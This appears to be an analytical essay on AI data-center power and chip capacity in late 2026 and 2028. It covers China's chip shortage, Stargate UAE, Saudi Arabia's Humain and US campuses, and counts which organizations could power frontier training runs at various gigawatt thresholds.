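Chinese companies are acting as if chips are scarce. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). In July the developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to reserve its computing for existing ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. But Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, entirely on Huawei chips, so the software problem makes training harder but does not prevent it.

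A change in US export policy could increase China's AI computing power faster than Chinese chip production can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in one year, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak rate and power rating as an H100, so the shipment would need about 4.4 GW of IT power. An American company would need years to find that much power at a few sites, but it is less than 0.4% of China's average electricity load.

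The case for a lasting Chinese advantage is stronger after 2030. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States by then, because it might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, just as American companies run into worse power shortages. Both parts are uncertain. The evidence suggests that chips will limit China before power does until at least 2028. Its surplus power will matter most if the chip shortage ends.

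### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates can buy Nvidia's best chips only with the U.S. government's permission. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1 GW first phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. OpenAI will use the first phase, Stargate UAE, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in it.

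Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as having no operating capacity on November 18. It estimated that the first two buildings would start running in December, with 200 MW of IT power, and that the full gigawatt would follow in January 2028. Both dates are weakly supported, because the latest satellite image was a year old and Epoch AI based the first date partly on comparing the site with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself more than a year late.

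If the two buildings open as planned, they will have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Horinger, with only slightly more power. Their power would nearly reach the 0.3 GW threshold.

Reported export agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. If these were GB200s, a year's allowance would use almost exactly the first 200 MW, but using 1 GW would take nearly five years. Later chips will probably draw more power each, so fewer would be needed. Even so, the allowance could delay the campus more than its electricity supply does. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

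The other 4 GW has been less certain since the war with Iran began in February 2026. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites and may put some facilities underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus would not rule out a large training run, because the UAE fits within the 1,000 km over which Nvidia has tested linked training. However, the developer would have to pay for the links between sites.

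The UAE also has much less electricity to spare than China. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started later and from a small base. Its 58 data centers had a combined 290.5 MW of IT capacity in 2024, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans to add 1.9 GW by 2030 and reach 6 GW by 2034. The Semafor article *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reported those targets in August 2025, when Humain had secured power for a 100 MW data center and was still negotiating for the rest.

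Humain expected its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). The company had local approval to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, but its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the purchase also depended on the US government. If the chips were GB200s, they would need only about 38 MW of IT power.

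The evidence from autumn 2026 shows construction and tendering but does not confirm that any large site is running. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor to build another 100 MW site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

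| Project | Operating in late 2026 | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 0 MW, November 18 | 200 MW IT, due December 2026 | 5 GW in total, scale not stated, May 2025 |
| Humain | No large site confirmed | 100 MW at Oxagon, scale not stated, September 2026 | 6 GW by 2034, scale not stated, August 2025 |

Much of Humain's capacity is for foreign customers. In October it expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the 84 MW is IT power, the full expansion would just pass the 0.1 GW threshold, but the 34 MW left after the American customer's share would not. The cloud company Nebius is the first customer at the Red Sea campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first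 customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain has also agreed to develop a 500 MW site with xAI, but Baxtel reports no location for it.

Even if both Gulf projects succeed, they may mostly add capacity for American developers. A Saudi or Emirati lab would need a share of the chips for its own training, and the US government would still control the supply of new ones.

### Europe and the rest of Asia

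No European site, and no Asian site outside China and the Gulf, is known to come close to a gigawatt. Epoch AI doesn't track every site, but it uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, so it would probably have noticed a rival to the five largest American ones. The non-American facilities it singles out are two sites in Johor, Malaysia, run by DayOne. The 0.1 GW threshold requires only 77 MW of IT power, and Europe's data centers already averaged about 7 GW of demand in 2024, so some European and Asian sites may well pass it. But a single gigawatt campus running at full power would use 3% of Britain's average load.

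## How many organizations could power a frontier training run

Few sites can supply a gigawatt, and each took well over a year to build. That suggests only a few organizations can train a leading model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A frontier training run needs at least a certain amount of power, at one site or at closely linked sites.
2. An organization that lacks that power cannot get it within one model generation.
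3. The organizations that have it will not supply outsiders on that scale.
4. Therefore only the present holders can train at the frontier.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises are vague about the amount of power and the length of a model generation. The amount of power could be anything from 0.1 to 5 GW. Generations vary in length. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3, but was still training Grok 5 ten months after Grok 4. One year is a reasonable working figure for a generation, and two years is generous.

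### Does a run need that much power in one place?

The evidence supports a threshold of about 0.3 GW for a frontier training run in 2026. GPT-5.5 used at most that much at Abilene, and the highest estimate for Grok 4 is 0.34 GW. Gigawatt runs are still a forecast, though some developer may have done one privately. No public evidence shows that staying at the frontier has required one.

One objection is that better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Ostrovsky writes that the money and energy needed to train a model to a fixed level are falling rapidly. Many more organizations can therefore train models that match earlier frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. In May 2026 Epoch AI also judged that open-weight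 models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the leading models.

But the leaders use the better methods too. Ostrovsky adds that larger models have more than used up the savings, so the power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year. A company with 0.1 GW can eventually match today's best model, but by then a rival with ten times the power will probably have a better one. The premise therefore holds for staying at the frontier, but not for reaching a fixed level of ability. The number of organizations that can train a model with a particular dangerous capability is likely to grow.

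Linking distant sites also weakens the premise, because a developer no longer needs one enormous campus. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the largest of the 23 sites has only about 800 MW, but the developer still needs 10 GW in total. Linking mostly helps companies that already have several large sites, such as Google and Microsoft.

### Can a newcomer get the power in time?

xAI is the best counterexample. It opened its first large site in the summer of 2024, and by February 2025 that site had more IT power than any other. Its second, Colossus 2, had nothing running in February 2025 and passed 1 GW of facility power around June 2026, about 16 months later. Abilene took about 30 months from the first land clearing to a gigawatt, if its last two buildings are running. A newcomer that had to wait for the grid would take longer still: Epoch AI put the processing time for connection requests of 200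 MW or more at over 55 months.

Several writers at Epoch AI argue that companies able to pay for the chips will be able to get the power. The fullest version of this argument is a December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and three colleagues, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* It argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already argued that a company willing to plan and pay for new power stations could go well beyond the existing supply.

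Electricity for a frontier training run costs much less than renting the computers. A 90-day gigawatt run would use about 1.6 TWh, which would cost $160 million at $100 per megawatt-hour. Renting the computers for those 90 days would cost $1.9–2.3 billion at SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures for cloud revenue, or $5.7 billion at the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June 2026. Doubling the price of electricity would add $160 million, about 3–8% of the rental cost.

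*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the opposite position, that electricity is the most binding limit on American computing. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) takes a view between the two, that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centers. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports a similar finding from the International Energy Agency, that power production and distribution are barely keeping up.

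Much of this disagreement comes from one side focusing on money and the other on time. Even a well-funded organization can't always get a transformer quickly. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out. Even OpenAI had trouble getting them. One of its managers told The Information in 2025 that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

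On-site gas avoids some of the wait, but it favors companies that are already rich. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem for developers without the roughly $5 billion that a gigawatt plant costs. Lenders want a signed customer, the customer wants a credible schedule, and a credible schedule requires deposits on equipment. Most of the large buyers are well-known companies. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in about the first eight months of 2026, and Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one Texas campus.

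An organization with tens of billions of dollars can therefore go from no capacity to a gigawatt in about two years. So the premise is false if a model generation lasts two years, but close to true if it lasts one, unless the newcomer can rent capacity.

### Will the holders supply outsiders?

An organization can develop frontier AI without owning the computers it uses. Anthropic became one of the leading developers while owning almost none of its own, and it now rents them from Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

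Anthropic was already a leading developer when SpaceX rented to it, and its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX's other large tenant is Google. The startup Reflection AI is a better test of what an outsider can get, and its $150 million a month buys far less. That would cover about 18,000 chips, or 37 MW of IT power, at the price Google pays per chip, and about 60 MW at Anthropic's June price. Both are below the 77 MW of IT power that the 0.1 GW threshold requires.

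Organizations that rent capacity can also lose it. From early 2027, SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice. Amazon's ten-year contract with Anthropic is far more secure, but Amazon had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Holders will supply outsiders that can pay on this scale, and so far those have been companies already at or near the frontier. Renting has enabled Anthropic and OpenAI to power a large run, but it has not yet done so for an unknown startup.

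### The count for late 2026

The two tables below compare the IT power at each site with the four thresholds. An organization counts as owning a site if it owns the computers there, even if it leases the buildings, so Oracle counts as the owner at Abilene. The rental column lists organizations that have no site or long contract of the required size but could plausibly rent, because they have a known supplier, budget or plan. Each organization appears once per row, under its strongest form of control.

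Most capacities come from Epoch AI's late November ranking and its site records, which include projections made around mid-2026. Where the records give only computing capacity, the conversion to power assumes GB200 chips unless stated otherwise. A question mark means the placement depends on more than Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

| Facility power (IT power) | Owns the site | Holds a long lease or contract | Could plausibly rent |
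|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW (77 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance?, Z.ai? | OpenAI, Anthropic | Reflection AI?, Cursor?, DeepSeek? |
| 0.3 GW (231 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Google, ByteDance? | OpenAI, Anthropic | None identified |
| 1 GW (769 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle?, Google? | Anthropic, OpenAI? | None identified |
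| 5 GW (3,846 MW) | None | None | None |

Excluding uncertain cases, twelve organizations pass 0.1 GW, eight pass 0.3 GW and three pass 1 GW. The count of twelve is a minimum, because Epoch AI's database omits many smaller sites.

Oracle and OpenAI reach 1 GW only if the last two buildings at Abilene are running, which Oracle has not confirmed. Google has no single site of that size. It would have to link its New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster campuses in Ohio, and Epoch AI would have to be underestimating them by a fifth. The three campuses were due to have about 640,000 H100-equivalents by late December, or roughly 640 MW of IT power at the average efficiency of Google's chips. Meta's Prometheus, with 676 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, with 636 MW, could also reach 1 GW if Epoch AI's estimates are too low.

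SpaceX meets the threshold as an owner, but it could not start a gigawatt run immediately. Anthropic's June rental takes about 220 MW of Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, and Google's chips would take another 230 MW if they are all there. That would leave about 800 MW, just above the threshold, before subtracting Cursor's share or any of Anthropic's later expansion. SpaceX would probably have to take capacity back from a tenant first.

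ByteDance's placement depends on whether it owns the chips at VNET's Ulanqab campus, which at 221 MW is also below the 0.3 GW threshold. Z.ai's placement is based on a gigawatt site that only one source has reported. Another organization may belong in the 0.3 GW row, because Epoch AI expected DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia to have 490,000 H100-equivalents (about 400 MW) by October, but it does not name a user.

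More organizations could power a run than could do so at the same time, because some depend on the same site. Amazon and Anthropic both pass 1 GW because of New Carlisle, and Oracle and OpenAI both depend on Abilene. Only three sites had enough power for a gigawatt run in late November, so at most three could have run at once without linking sites. A 5 GW run would have needed the world's five largest sites, which belong to five different companies.

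### The count for 2028

The second table covers the end of 2028 and assumes that sites already under construction open roughly when Epoch AI expects.

| Facility power (IT power) | Owns the site | Holds a long lease or contract | Could plausibly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW (77 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Huawei, Alibaba, G42, Nscale, SoftBank?, ByteDance?, DeepSeek?, Z.ai?, Humain? | OpenAI, Anthropic | Reflection AI?, Cursor? |
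| 0.3 GW (231 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Fluidstack, CoreWeave?, Nscale?, Huawei?, G42?, SoftBank?, ByteDance?, DeepSeek?, Z.ai? | OpenAI, Anthropic | Reflection AI? |
| 1 GW (769 MW) | SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft, Google, G42?, SoftBank?, Z.ai? | OpenAI, Anthropic | None identified |
| 5 GW (3,846 MW) | SpaceX? | OpenAI? | None identified |

The largest change is at 1 GW, where the firm count, which excludes uncertain cases, rises from three organizations to eight. Microsoft joins through Fairwater Wisconsin and Meta through Hyperion. Google joins through its Goodnight campus in Texas, which Epoch AI expected to have 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027. If Goodnight's chips are as efficient as those planned for Hyperion, they would need about 880 MW of IT power. The same eight organizations could already power a 0.3 GW run in 2026, so the firm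 count includes no new developers.

G42 needs the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE and enough American chips to fill it. SoftBank needs its Milam site, which Epoch AI does not expect until the very end of the year. Epoch AI names no user for a site that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, so the site might add a ninth organization or give one of the eight more capacity. It is probably behind schedule, since Epoch AI had projected 990,000 H100-equivalents there by mid-November 2026, which would have ranked it third in the world, but it was not in the top five later that month.

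No site with a firm date comes near 5 GW. OpenAI's three Texas sites should together have about 3.1 GW of IT power if they all finish on time. OpenAI could pass the threshold by linking them to Doña Ana in New Mexico, but that is the least certain of its large sites.

SpaceX could power a frontier training run with one campus. It has asked for up to 6 GW for a site in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 on November 27, 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county had not approved the project, and the state's attorney general had asked to delay a vote planned for December 9. SpaceX estimated that the grid upgrades would cost $3.6 billion.

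Colossus 3 is part of SpaceX's plan to build about 13 GW in 2027, roughly as much as Google built between 1999 and 2026, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They counted 3.6 GW under construction and identified sites for more than 9 GW. They think the plan is possible, though many readers of their earlier article called even 10 GW impossible. If SpaceX built half of the planned capacity and kept renting to others, the empty cell for gigawatt rentals would probably be filled, because a newcomer would need only money and SpaceX's consent.

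The power needed for a frontier run may also keep growing. If a run needed 0.3 GW in April 2026 and the requirement grows 2.6-fold a year, as EPRI's figures imply, it will reach 2 GW in April 2028. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta should each have a site of about that size by mid-2028, and Colossus 2 would fall just short. By December 2028 the requirement would be nearly 4 GW, more than any single site is firmly scheduled to have, so either developers will link sites by then or growth will slow.

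### Power to train and ability to train

An organization can have enough power for a frontier run without being able to train a frontier model. Oracle is the clearest example, because it rents out its computers and does not develop frontier models. CoreWeave and Fluidstack are smaller examples. Amazon and Microsoft train their own models, but Epoch AI considers their labs less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more IT power than SpaceXAI used in total at the end of 2025.

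Five of the eight organizations that reach 0.3 GW are frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The other three are Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. Of the five developers, Anthropic and SpaceX reach 1 GW in late 2026, OpenAI and Google might, and Meta does not. All five should pass 1 GW by the end of 2028.

Once an organization has secured power, chips are its largest remaining expense. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site with 1 GW of facility power costs about $29 billion, including $20 billion for servers and networking. A 5 GW site would cost nearly $150 billion. Chinese companies also face export controls on chips.

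A developer must also pay for the research behind the final run, which at OpenAI takes more than three times as much computing as the run. Renting reduces the initial cost, but landlords usually want commitments of several years. Reflection AI could pay $6.3 billion under a contract that is too small for even a 0.1 GW run.

Staff are harder to count, but Meta's experience suggests they matter a lot. Meta already owned more computing capacity than OpenAI rented when it offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. Anthropic became a leading developer with less capacity than OpenAI, so the amount of power does not determine whose model is best among the companies that can power a run.

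### Published counts and views on concentration

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, a LessWrong essay from June 2025, predicted that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have enough computing for the gigawatt systems of 2026, because such systems were becoming too expensive for other companies to finance. But Amazon's campus for Anthropic and SpaceX's Colossus 2 both reached a gigawatt before OpenAI's site, and Google still had no single site of that size. The essay was right that few companies would reach a gigawatt, but it underestimated how quickly investors would fund the other companies.

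The number of sites is also a poor guide to the number of developers. Quartz (2026) reported that each of the five gigawatt sites Epoch AI expected in 2026 had a different operator, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not run the sites they use.

Power for AI looks much less concentrated when measured by the number of large data centers. Morales cites 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, an average of more than 0.5 GW each. But a few companies own or rent many of the largest sites, and most of these sites are in the United States. Only three of the roughly 60 largest were in China in mid-2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

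AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that public investment in AI infrastructure would make the present concentration harder to undo. In its view, the public would bear the financial and material costs for years, and the spending would commit the country to the path the dominant companies have chosen. Long utility contracts give this some support, since the plants for Hyperion will outlast Meta's first commitment by 15 years. But power contracts have not kept the same companies in the lead, as SpaceX and Anthropic both overtook richer companies in the size of the sites they could use.

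Epoch AI describes a different route to concentration, through the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. In an illustration Epoch AI calls naive, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. This would require investors to keep funding growth at that rate. But if it happened, newcomers would have little computing left to rent, and the claim that outsiders cannot get enough power would be much closer to the truth than it was in 2026.
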